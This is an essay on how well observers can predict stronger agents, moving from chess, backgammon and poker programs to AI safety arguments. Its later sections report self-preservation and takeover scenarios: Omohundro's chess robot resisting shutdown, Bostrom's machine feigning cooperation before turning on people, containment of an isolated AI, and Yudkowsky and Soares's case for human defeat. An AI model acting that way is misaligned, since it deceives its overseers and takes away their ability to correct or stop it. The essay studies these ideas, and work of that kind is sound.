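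Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers, reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that a player rated 2767 on Lichess would break even against the queenless version of Leela when it has White, and a player rated 2607 would do so when it has Black. These figures are for games with three minutes per player and two seconds added per move. On the same scale, titotal's rating was 1200.

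| Missing piece | Engine | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Stockfish 14 | titotal | titotal lost 1 game in 10 |
| Queen | Leela, fast games | Lichess players | Even at a Lichess rating of 2607 to 2767 |
| Rook | Stockfish 14 | titotal | titotal won about 2% |
| Rook | Leela, slow games | Average rating 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Rook | Leela, fast games | Top-50 grandmasters | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |

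The rook results for Leela come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In the slow games, each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. No player who started a rook up beat Leela with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%. Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, so the project estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the human players. Forecasting the result of a handicap game therefore requires knowing the time limit as well as the players and the missing piece.

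Even the people who run the programs find the results hard to predict. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive fast games against Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave players more time. It then took more than 400 games at the slower speed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize, scoring 20 to 14 after a losing first day. Some players rated above the program's estimated level had failed to break even.

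The observer also has to know what result the engine will accept. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves while still far behind. In Jerusalem, the weaker players tended to accept such draws and the stronger players played on, so Leela performed better against the stronger players. A forecaster who assumed only that Leela would play for a win would have expected fewer draws.

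*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that results from casual online games overstate Leela's strength, because people who keep winning stop playing or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing try again. People may also play worse than usual because they copy Leela's speed. The author guesses that the resulting ratings are a couple of hundred points too high. The Jerusalem games avoid much of this problem, but only 31 of them involved a missing rook.

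With enough such games, results become predictable again. The project estimates from its data that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela if it started without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. But these estimates come from measuring a particular program under particular conditions, and nobody could have derived them just from knowing that Leela is far stronger than any person.

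### When the stronger player only draws

Between two strong engines, the most likely result is often a draw, even if one is clearly better. According to the encyclopaedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. In 1,200 more games from popular openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. An observer who knew that AlphaZero was stronger and predicted that it would win each game would have been right 28% of the time in the first match and 24% in the second. An observer who predicted only that it would not lose would have been right 100% and 98% of the time.

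An observer can't choose between these bets from ratings alone. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 in the first match, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, but a player could also score 64 by winning 64 games and losing 36. The two records give the same expected score but very different chances of a draw. Organisers of engine tournaments often start games from openings that favour one side, because otherwise too many games would be drawn. The observer then also needs to know the opening.

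If both players were perfect, neither could be stronger, and the result would depend only on the starting position. Checkers programs can already play this way using the proof that the game is a draw. An observer who knows about the proof can be certain that two such programs will draw, without being able to predict any of their moves.

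## What changes when a game has chance or hidden information?

The chess-engine argument can extend beyond games without luck, such as chess and checkers, but chance affects its two claims differently. In a dice game, a weaker observer still can't name all of a stronger player's moves, and is also much less sure who will win. In a card game, good players choose partly at random, so even an equally strong observer can't tell what they will do next.

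### Dice

In backgammon, each player has 15 checkers on a board of 24 points. Players take turns rolling two dice and moving their checkers by the numbers shown. The first to get all their checkers off the board wins. *Estimating Winning Probabilities in Backgammon Races* (2019) notes that computer players are now better than the best human players.

The copying argument still works because the roll comes before the move. An observer who could name the program's move after every roll would win as often as the program, so a weaker observer must sometimes guess wrong.

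An observer who had to name the move before the roll would usually fail, and so would the program, because two dice can produce 21 different rolls and even the most likely ones each come up only one time in 18. The observer could instead name a move for each of the 21 rolls, and the copying argument would then apply to the whole list.

Dice do much more damage to the outcome claim. The First Internet Backgammon Server (FIBS), an online playing site, uses a variant of the Elo formula to predict who will win a match. As *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) reports, the favourite's chance of winning is

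P = 1 − 1/(10^(D√N/2000) + 1),

where D is the favourite's rating lead and N is the number of points needed to win the match. A one-point match is a single game.

| Rating lead | 1-point match | 5-point match | 9-point match | 25-point match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| 400 | 61% | 74% | 80% | 91% |
| 500 | 64% | 78% | 85% | 95% |

For a 25-point match, √N is 5 and the formula becomes the one used in chess, so a 400-point lead gives the stronger player the same 91% chance of winning as in a single chess game. In a one-point match, the same lead is equivalent to only an 80-point lead in chess. New players on FIBS start at 1500 and the best reach over 2000, so a player rated 1500 should win more than a third of one-point matches against one of the best.

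These percentages are estimates from one rating system. The 2015 article expresses doubt that there is a strong theoretical reason for the square root. Backgammon Galaxy, a newer site, has revised its own model since 2023 and fixed a bug that gave the wrong expected win rate when two players were within 100 points of each other.

The copying argument also guarantees fewer errors when results differ less. Against an opponent as strong as the observer, a program with a 400-point lead wins 61% of single games and the observer wins 50%. If each player makes 25 moves per game, the difference of 0.11 guarantees an error rate of at least 0.11/25, or about 0.4%, which is about one wrong guess every nine games. In chess, the same rating lead guaranteed an error rate of at least 1.3%.

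The true error rate is probably much higher, because later rolls often make up for a bad move. If no wrong guess lowered the observer's chance of winning by more than two percentage points, the observer would have to disagree with the program in at least 0.11/(0.02 × 25), or 22%, of the positions that the observer's own play reached.

### How many games does it take to see who is better?

Suppose one player wins 55% of games against another, with no draws. After n games, the better player leads by 0.1n wins on average. Luck typically moves this lead up or down by about √n. The average lead grows faster than the effect of luck, so the better player will almost certainly be ahead eventually, but this can take many games.

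To be ahead with 95% probability, the better player needs an average lead 1.645 times as large as the typical effect of luck:

0.1n = 1.645 × 0.995√n, which gives n ≈ 270.

The factor 0.995 is there because the games are not quite even. The number of games rises steeply as the players get closer in strength.

| Share of games the better player wins | Games needed to be ahead with 95% probability |
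|---|---|
| 60% | 65 |
| 55% | 270 |
| 52.5% | 1,080 |
| 51% | 6,800 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games needed. The calculation also roughly justifies the square root in the FIBS formula, because the average lead divided by the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of the number of games.

The outcome claim can therefore hold for a long series and fail for a single game. Someone who bets on the player with a 55% chance of winning the next game will lose 45% of the time, even if they know the players' exact strengths.

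Luck also makes it harder to tell which player is stronger. Backgammon players get around this by having a program grade their decisions. *Overall rating*, a section of the manual for the free program GNU Backgammon, defines a player's error rate as the total size of their mistakes divided by the number of non-trivial decisions. The error rate in the copying argument, by contrast, counts all wrong guesses equally. Grading can identify the better player after far fewer games than results can, because it ignores who rolled well. But the grades are only as reliable as the program, and an observer without such a program has to rely on results.

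### Choosing at random on purpose

In matching pennies, two players each place a penny heads up or tails up without seeing the other's coin. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A player who tosses their coin wins half the games on average, whatever the opponent does. Tossing the coin is a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

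An observer can know this strategy completely and play it equally well with their own coin, but on average they will still guess the other player's next choice correctly only half the time, and ten choices in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. The copying argument doesn't explain these errors, because it applies only when the observer is weaker. The player doesn't need any intelligence to be this unpredictable. A child tossing a fair coin would, on average, win half the games against a superintelligence that could not see or influence the toss.

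If neither player uses chance, the game becomes what Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls an arms race in computing resources. Building on Legg's work, he showed that a program with enough resources to learn an accurate model of any opponent in some class can predict those opponents and always win. In his experiments, two programs recorded each other's behaviour in tables that started at equal size. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered.

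Predicting and playing are the same skill in this game, so a program that loses must have predicted wrongly, which fits the move claim well. But the losing program can protect itself by choosing at random more often, which Hibbard found made the contest stable. An opponent that predicts every non-random choice wins 75% of the games if the program tosses a coin on half its turns, and 50% if it tosses a coin on every turn.

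### Bluffing and hidden cards

Poker players have to vary their actions because their opponents can't see their cards. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one player bets another $100 on the last round, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent can fold, or call by paying $100 for the chance to win the $200 now in the pot. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 the other two times, so it breaks even on average. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent can profit by always calling; if less often, the opponent can fold, and the strong hands earn less. An observer who knows the ideal proportion still can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff.

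The value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, and an ordinary chess engine's method doesn't account for this. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an expected value of zero, so the program might play rock every time. The opponent could switch to paper and win every game.

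Poker programs instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the rules don't favour either side. In rock-paper-scissors, that player can't win on average either. Poker is complicated enough that opponents make mistakes, and the equilibrium player profits from them.

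With mixed strategies, the copying argument applies to probabilities instead of single actions. Suppose an observer could see a program's cards and knew the exact probability of each action it might take in every situation. The observer could then choose at random with the same probabilities and get the same results on average. A weaker observer must therefore have some of the probabilities wrong. In chess, where an engine may play one move with certainty, this means getting some moves wrong.

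Programs have come close to finding such probabilities for a whole game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) mentions an earlier program that nearly solved limit Texas hold'em, a simpler two-player game with about 10¹³ decision points. Someone with that solution could play almost perfectly but still could not say whether a perfect opponent was about to bluff.

### Poker programs against professionals

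The two-player no-limit version, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played it against four leading professionals for 120,000 hands over 20 days.

Libratus had worked out its basic strategy by playing against itself. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse other actions would have done and then chose the more profitable ones more often, which gradually improved its average strategy. During the match, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand. Overnight, it worked out better responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often but its strategy did not yet cover well. It also randomly varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% between hands so that its opponents had to keep adjusting.

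Poker programs can also become too predictable. Removing actions that Libratus's basic strategy rarely chose, along with other adjustments, seemed to improve its results against an earlier program, though the difference was within the margin of error. Brown and Sandholm warn that removing rare actions makes a strategy easier to predict and exploit. The full version of Libratus kept these actions in the last two betting rounds.

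Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets, and was $100 in this match. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards in pairs of games with the sides reversed. The researchers calculated a probability of 0.0002 that luck alone would produce such a result. The calculation assumes the hands are independent, which is only roughly right because both sides adapted during the match.

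That probability implies that luck moved the result of a typical hand by about 14 big blinds, roughly 100 times Libratus's average profit. A player with that advantage would need to play about 25,000 hands to have a 95% chance of being ahead. An observer who knew exactly how strong Libratus was could have been very confident that it would win the match, but would have had little idea who would win the next hand.

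The copying argument guarantees very little here. Each player started every hand with 200 big blinds, so the best and worst possible results differed by 400 big blinds. A professional who played differently from Libratus in only one hand out of about 2,700 could fall behind by 0.147 big blinds per hand, if each difference turned the largest possible win into the largest possible loss. The professionals surely differed from Libratus far more often, but we can't prove this from their losses alone.

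In 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em. In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In another experiment, Carnegie Mellon University reports, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost.

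Ten thousand hands would normally be too few to separate skill from luck. With as much luck as in the Libratus match, the standard error, or typical error in the measured average, would have been about 0.14 big blinds per hand. The researchers therefore used AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result was due to luck, such as being dealt good cards, and subtracts it. After this correction, Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand in the main experiment, with a standard error of 0.025. A program no better than its opponents would do that well about 3% of the time. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus had.

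There was less theoretical reason to expect Pluribus to win, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losses with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each choose their part in a different equilibrium may end up close together. The main reason to expect Pluribus to win was therefore its record. It used a fixed strategy against all opponents, so an observer could in principle have learned its probabilities by watching enough hands, but still could not have predicted its action when it chose at random.

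These matches show what the programs could do in 2017 and 2019, not how strong poker programs are now.

### Roulette

At a fair roulette wheel, no number is a better choice than any other, so no player can be stronger than another. The copying argument depends on a difference in ability, so it doesn't apply here. A superintelligence that could only choose numbers would do no better than anyone else, although an observer might have no idea which number it would choose.

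The long-run result is still easy to predict. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, a bet on red wins 18 times in 37, so someone who makes 10,000 bets of $1 on red loses about $270 on average and has less than a 1% chance of finishing ahead. Predicting this requires knowing the rules and the number of bets, but nothing about the player's goals or abilities.

A real roulette wheel, however, is partly predictable. In the early 1960s, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a wearable computer that used the speeds of the ball and wheel to predict roughly where the ball would land. For someone who had that device and could bet after the ball was moving, roulette was partly a game of skill. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly argues that a coin toss may be pure chance to a person but predictable to a robot with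 a high-speed camera. How much of a game is luck therefore depends partly on what the player can measure, and a more capable agent may be able to measure more.

### How quickly a pinball becomes unpredictable

There are physical limits to this. The post on LessWrong is a copy of an essay by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a research group. In it, Heninger (2023) calculates how long anyone could predict a pinball bouncing among three round disks. He assumes a flat board without friction and perfectly elastic collisions. The disks have radius R and are at least a distance L apart. He compares two possible paths of the ball that start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart:

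1. The two paths meet the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is at least d/R, measured in radians.
2. The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrives, so the directions of the two paths now differ by twice as much, or at least 2d/R.
3. The ball travels at least L to the next disk, by which point the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

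Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, this is a factor of 5, so

error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × d.

An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the disk might miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out much better aim, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that not even a superintelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

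Better aim helps little. An initial error of 0.1 mm, about the width of a hair, grows to 1.25 cm after three bounces and more than 6 cm after four. An error a million times smaller grows to about half a centimetre after 11 bounces. A millionfold improvement therefore gives both the player and the observer about eight more bounces before the error reaches a similar size.

### Plans that allow for bad luck

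Heninger also argues that chaos limits how well any intelligence can perform, because an agent can't plan to do consistently well when it can't predict what will happen. But he acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the board where it bounces unpredictably.

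Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball* took this as a refutation of his conclusion. In the longest reply, a commenter objects that he had calculated how far ahead anyone could predict an idealised ball but had not shown any limit on a player's score. The commenter imagines an agent with two options, one that leads to complete chaos and another that always earns the maximum reward. The agent can learn to take the second option every time without being able to predict anything about the first. Another commenter quotes the essayist Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

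Agents can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose a player could locate the ball to within 0.1 mm after each bounce and nudge it back on course. After a fairly direct hit, the error would be around 0.5 mm at the next disk, where the player could correct it again. The player could then keep the ball on course for 1,200 bounces as reliably as for 12. The same reply cites fusion reactors, where fast control systems contain a hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Correction works only if the agent can act quickly enough on the thing it wants to control. A pinball player can't touch the ball between the disks, so would have to alter the machine or, as some commenters suggested, cheat with a magnet.

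*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that Heninger's kind of argument would also imply that people can't carry out plans, yet they do so in a world full of chaotic systems. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is, and according to the essay there is no good reason to assume they have. But the essay doesn't show how much more there is to find, and critics who stress the limits of long-range planning think the remaining advantage may be small.

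Another commenter on the pinball post points out that an AI can beat people without overcoming the limits set by physics. The best human player would win almost every competition if they never got tired or distracted, and could enter many more if they could play in several places at once. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, as in the 270-game calculation. It helps even more when one success is enough. A plan that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

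Repeating a favorable bet helps only if the agent can afford to lose some of the time. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet who stakes everything every time has a 0.25% chance of surviving ten bets. With $100 in reserve and bets of $1, the same person's chance of ever going broke is about two in a billion. An observer who expects the better gambler to come out ahead needs to know how much that gambler stakes each time, as well as how good the bets are.

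The weaker side may prefer to take larger risks. A poker player who knows they are outclassed can bet all their chips on the first hand without looking at their cards. If the stronger player calls with a pair of aces, the best possible starting hand, the weaker player still wins about 15% of the time. Their chance of coming out ahead would be much smaller over thousands of hands at small stakes.

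## What can be foreseen about a more capable agent outside a board game?

Anyone who bets on a chess engine knows its goal is to win, can learn all the rules, and can list every legal move in a position. Outside board games, observers may have none of these advantages. They then have to base forecasts about a more capable agent on how people built it, how it has behaved so far, or general reasoning about what capable agents do.

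### What chess supplies and the world does not

Deep Blue had one goal, which its programmers wrote into the program. A machine with two goals is harder to predict. *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, describes a chess program that is also meant to play checkers. Before each action it has to weigh one game against the other, and an observer who doesn't know the weights can't tell which game it will choose.

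Even a system's developers may not know what goals it learned in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to solve labyrinths or to seek out red floors, and its training would look the same either way. The difference might appear only if somebody gave it red paint and it started painting the ground.

They use this example to dispute the idea that knowing a system's goal is enough, the way a spectator can trust AlphaGo's next move to bring it closer to winning. They accept that a known, built-in goal would solve the problem, but see no way to build one into the systems most likely to lead to general AI, so people would have to infer the goal from the behaviour they were trying to predict.

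In chess, both players also know exactly how each move changes the position. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the world, and some of the biggest gaps concern how other people will react. An observer who correctly guesses an agent's plan may therefore still be wrong about what it will lead to.

There is also no complete list of moves outside a board game. *Real is rich*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, lists some ways a person could try to win a real game of chess besides playing well, such as annoying the opponent, offering candy in return for a win, switching pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated. An ordinary engine can do none of these things because it can only output a move. An agent with more ways to act might do them, and an observer who had studied only chess would not expect them.

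### Options the observer would not think of

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. This depends on the domain. According to *Rich domain*, another entry on the same site, a domain is rich for a particular observer when its options are too numerous and irregular for the observer to find all the best strategies, and when the observer can't easily rule events out from what they know about how the domain works.

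The entry lists examples in order, starting with noughts and crosses, chess and Go as abstract games. Real-world noughts and crosses follows them because a physical game also involves players and a room. The entry also describes an evolutionary program, which improves designs by trial and selection. The program's designers wanted a circuit that generated a regular signal, but the program turned transistors into a radio that picked one up from its surroundings. The program was far less intelligent than the people it surprised, so the example is evidence only that physical domains are rich.

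*Strong uncontainability* sets out arguments about the harder case, in which people wouldn't recognise a plan as a good one even if they saw it. In favour, it points to domains that people only partly understand, such as human psychology, which is complicated and has often been exploited in surprising ways. It also argues that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated many solutions of the 20th, although both belonged to the same species, and that there is no obvious reason why the present generation should be the first to know all the laws of nature. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) similarly argues that human cognitive abilities are extraordinarily limited, and asks whether human mathematics is limited too, since people formulate it in human language.

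People understand some domains well enough to rule out certain outcomes, however intelligent the agent. Chemists know enough about reactions to be confident that no agent can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. There is a weaker argument against faster-than-light travel to new places. If it were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

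The historical argument is good evidence that there are options nobody has thought of. But the 20th century's advantage came from a thousand years of experiments as well as thought, so it doesn't show how quickly a clever agent could find such options. The argument from physics is reliable where it applies, but it rules out too little. An observer who is sure that an agent can't make gold from lead still doesn't know which of the countless possible things it will do.

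*Real is rich* gives a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence would be cognitively uncontainable, unless it can only report whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. It offers this figure to make a vague claim definite and gives no calculation for it. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether people who confined an AI to an isolated computer and allowed it only very limited output could be 80% confident that they had contained it, or only 20%.

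### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Even an observer who can't list an agent's options may be able to predict its aims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even one as odd as calculating decimals of pi. An observer therefore can't infer an agent's goal from its intelligence. But Bostrom describes three ways people might still predict what a superintelligence would pursue.

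The first way to predict a more capable agent is from its design. If the builders succeed in giving the agent a stable goal, it will pursue that goal, and more intelligence will help it do so. An observer could make this forecast before the agent exists by asking who will build it and what they will want. In an earlier comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that this could leave a fairly small number of possible futures, one for each set of values that influential people are likely to have. Yampolskiy objects that people may know the goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better, and that most ways of reaching a desirable result have undesirable side effects.

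An observer might also foresee an agent's motives if the agent inherited them from a human. A digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives even after somebody made it more intelligent, but Bostrom warns that the copying or the later changes could easily corrupt them.

Finally, some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples are staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine that calculates pi can calculate more digits if nobody switches it off and it has more computers. Predicting that an agent will pursue such aims should work better for more intelligent agents, because these agents are more likely to notice what would help them.

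But these aims aren't universal, and Bostrom describes many exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. One with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence. If an agent has equally powerful competitors, they may already have taken the resources within its reach. But even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could use them to keep checking that there really are 32, if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking.

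The exceptions matter because Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, but an observer has to predict one agent in one situation. A machine that must deliver a letter by noon has a reason to survive until noon and perhaps none afterwards. Yampolskiy goes further than Bostrom, writing that all sufficiently intelligent agents will share these intermediate aims and that the aims all reduce to becoming as intelligent as possible. The agent with good advisers is a counterexample.

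Bostrom also says that his argument doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. A superintelligence might pursue the expected aims by counterintuitive means, possibly using physics that nobody has discovered. This is the same as the outcome claim about chess, except that the observer predicts an intermediate aim instead of a win.

### Do self-improving systems become economically rational?

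In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether anyone could predict how a system would behave after many generations of improving itself. He argued that such systems would converge on the rational agent of economic theory, which goes back to John von Neumann. This agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

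Inconsistent preferences are wasteful, which gives a system a reason to remove them. Suppose a system would pay $1 to exchange an apple for a banana, $1 to exchange the banana for a cherry, and $1 to exchange the cherry for an apple. A trader could make all three exchanges with it, leaving it with its original apple and $3 less. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would do better to rank the three fruits consistently.

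Omohundro (2008) identified several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, including a drive to protect its utility function from changes. His opening example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought would resist being turned off because it could not win games while off. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so an observer has to know what the designers did to counteract them.

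Bostrom is less sure that intelligence removes every inconsistency. A clever bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by being inconsistent, so fixing its beliefs may not be worth the effort.

Even if Omohundro is right, an observer who knows that an agent is economically rational still needs to know its utility function and beliefs to predict what it will do. A chess engine is close to economically rational, yet a club player mispredicts about half its moves.

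### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

AI safety researchers use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about an agent whose exact actions the reasoner cannot predict, such as an AI's own successor. The LessWrong wiki entry *Vingean reflection* counts the decision to run Deep Blue as an example, because the programmers were confident in the machine because they understood how it searched.

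The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tried to make this kind of belief precise. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out that the usual theory of expected utility doesn't help. An agent would ordinarily need to know what a successor would do in each situation to calculate the expected utility of building it, but by the copying argument, the agent can't know this when the successor is more capable.

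Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs. Such an agent can prove something about every action its successor might take without knowing which one the successor will choose. But this approach has a difficulty. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* introduces it with an example in which an agent A builds an agent B to achieve a goal, and both reason in the same formal logic, L.

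1. A programs B to act only after B has proved in L that the action will achieve the goal.
2. A can check that B's program follows this rule, so A knows that L contains a proof for every action B takes.
3. To conclude that the actions really will achieve the goal, A must also assume that whatever L proves is true.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent logic of this kind can't prove this about itself in general. It can prove "if L proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can prove anyway.

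A would therefore have to work through B's proofs itself, which the method was meant to avoid. A could instead give B a weaker logic that can be proved reliable in L, but B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker logic, and so on.

The difficulty arises when A demands a proof. Deep Blue's programmers had no proof that its moves were good, and it lost its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

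### Predicting an agent from what it has done

Many observers can't examine an agent's design and have only a record of its behaviour. Bostrom explains why such a record can mislead. His pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people as long as this produces more digits, then turn against them when it expects that to produce more.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind calculated how much an observer can learn from a record of an agent's behaviour in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of how its surroundings work, and that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume what they call grounding, which means that the agent is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where it was observed. The observer has seen the results of each possible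 decision there, including how much utility it produced.

Something then fixes one or more features of the environment, and both the agent and the observer know about the change. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two options, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

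The observer knows only that the agent's model must fit the record. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two decisions' expected utilities under a given model the preference gap. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer can rule out a decision if a particular alternative has a higher expected utility in every model that fits the record, meaning that the lowest possible gap in the alternative's favour is above zero.

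Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. For each decision, the record shows what happens in some cases but not in others. In the unknown cases, the observer assumes the worst possible result for the alternative and the best possible result for the suspect decision. If the alternative is still better, the agent will not take the suspect decision. Otherwise, two models fit the record but lead to different choices.

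In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. In the record, 40% of patients are at level A. All of these recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Among all patients, treatment 1 works for 60% and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Anyone with the record could predict this choice.

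Now the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level A. The record shows only how the 40% who had this level without the second drug respond. If the second drug moved the other 60% to level A, perhaps all of them would recover, or perhaps none would.

| Treatment | Recovery rate if none of the other 60% recover | Recovery rate if all of them recover |
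|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |

In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures 40% of patients while treatment 0 cures 80%, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it cures 20% while treatment 1 cures 100%, a gap of −0.8. Both gaps are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit the record equally well. An AI with the first model expects treatment 1 to cure 80% of the patients on the drug and treatment 0 to cure 20%, so it chooses treatment 1. With the second model, it expects 40% and 80%, so it chooses treatment 0.

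The observer would do better if level A had been more common in the record. If the success rates at level A stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of the patients had that level, because the cases left open would be too few to make up the difference. Records from several environments help for the same reason.

Bellot and colleagues then weaken their assumptions, which lowers the worst-case gaps.

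| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the record exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's beliefs match the record approximately | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of truly healthy patients as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |

If the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the gap could be as low as −1 for any pair of decisions, so the observer can learn nothing from the record about what the AI will do.

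None of these limits depends on the AI being more intelligent than the observer. The AI has only two options, and even an observer with unlimited time and computing power would face the same limits, because the record doesn't show what the AI believes about cases that never came up. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules determine what every move does, even in a position nobody has seen before.

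Greater ability could even make the medical AI easier to predict. If an observer knew how the second drug affected patients, and had good reason to think the AI had worked it out too, the observer could predict its choice by comparing the two recovery rates. The theorem also concerns only what the record can rule out for certain. A doctor who considers one of the two models much more plausible than the other might still predict the AI's decision with some confidence.

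### Can anyone predict a defeat without predicting the method?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the chess comparison to superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people in conflict with a superintelligence would lose, even though nobody can foresee how. Their story of how this might happen is meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

The chess comparison is a good answer to critics who won't believe in the danger until somebody explains exactly what the machine would do. A beginner can't explain how Stockfish will win but should still expect to lose, because Stockfish is trying to win and plays far better. Being unable to describe an agent's method isn't itself evidence that it will win. Predicting that requires knowing the agent's goal and how much better it is at the contest in question.

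Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training doesn't let developers choose the goals a system ends up with, and that a superintelligence could serve most goals better by using resources that people need to live. This relies on Bostrom's argument from intermediate aims, which gives a reason to expect conflict but doesn't measure how likely it is. Forecasters can judge ability in chess from the results of thousands of games, but they have no record of contests with a superintelligence. People would also start with far more resources, and titotal's games against Stockfish showed that a large enough advantage can outweigh a huge difference in skill.

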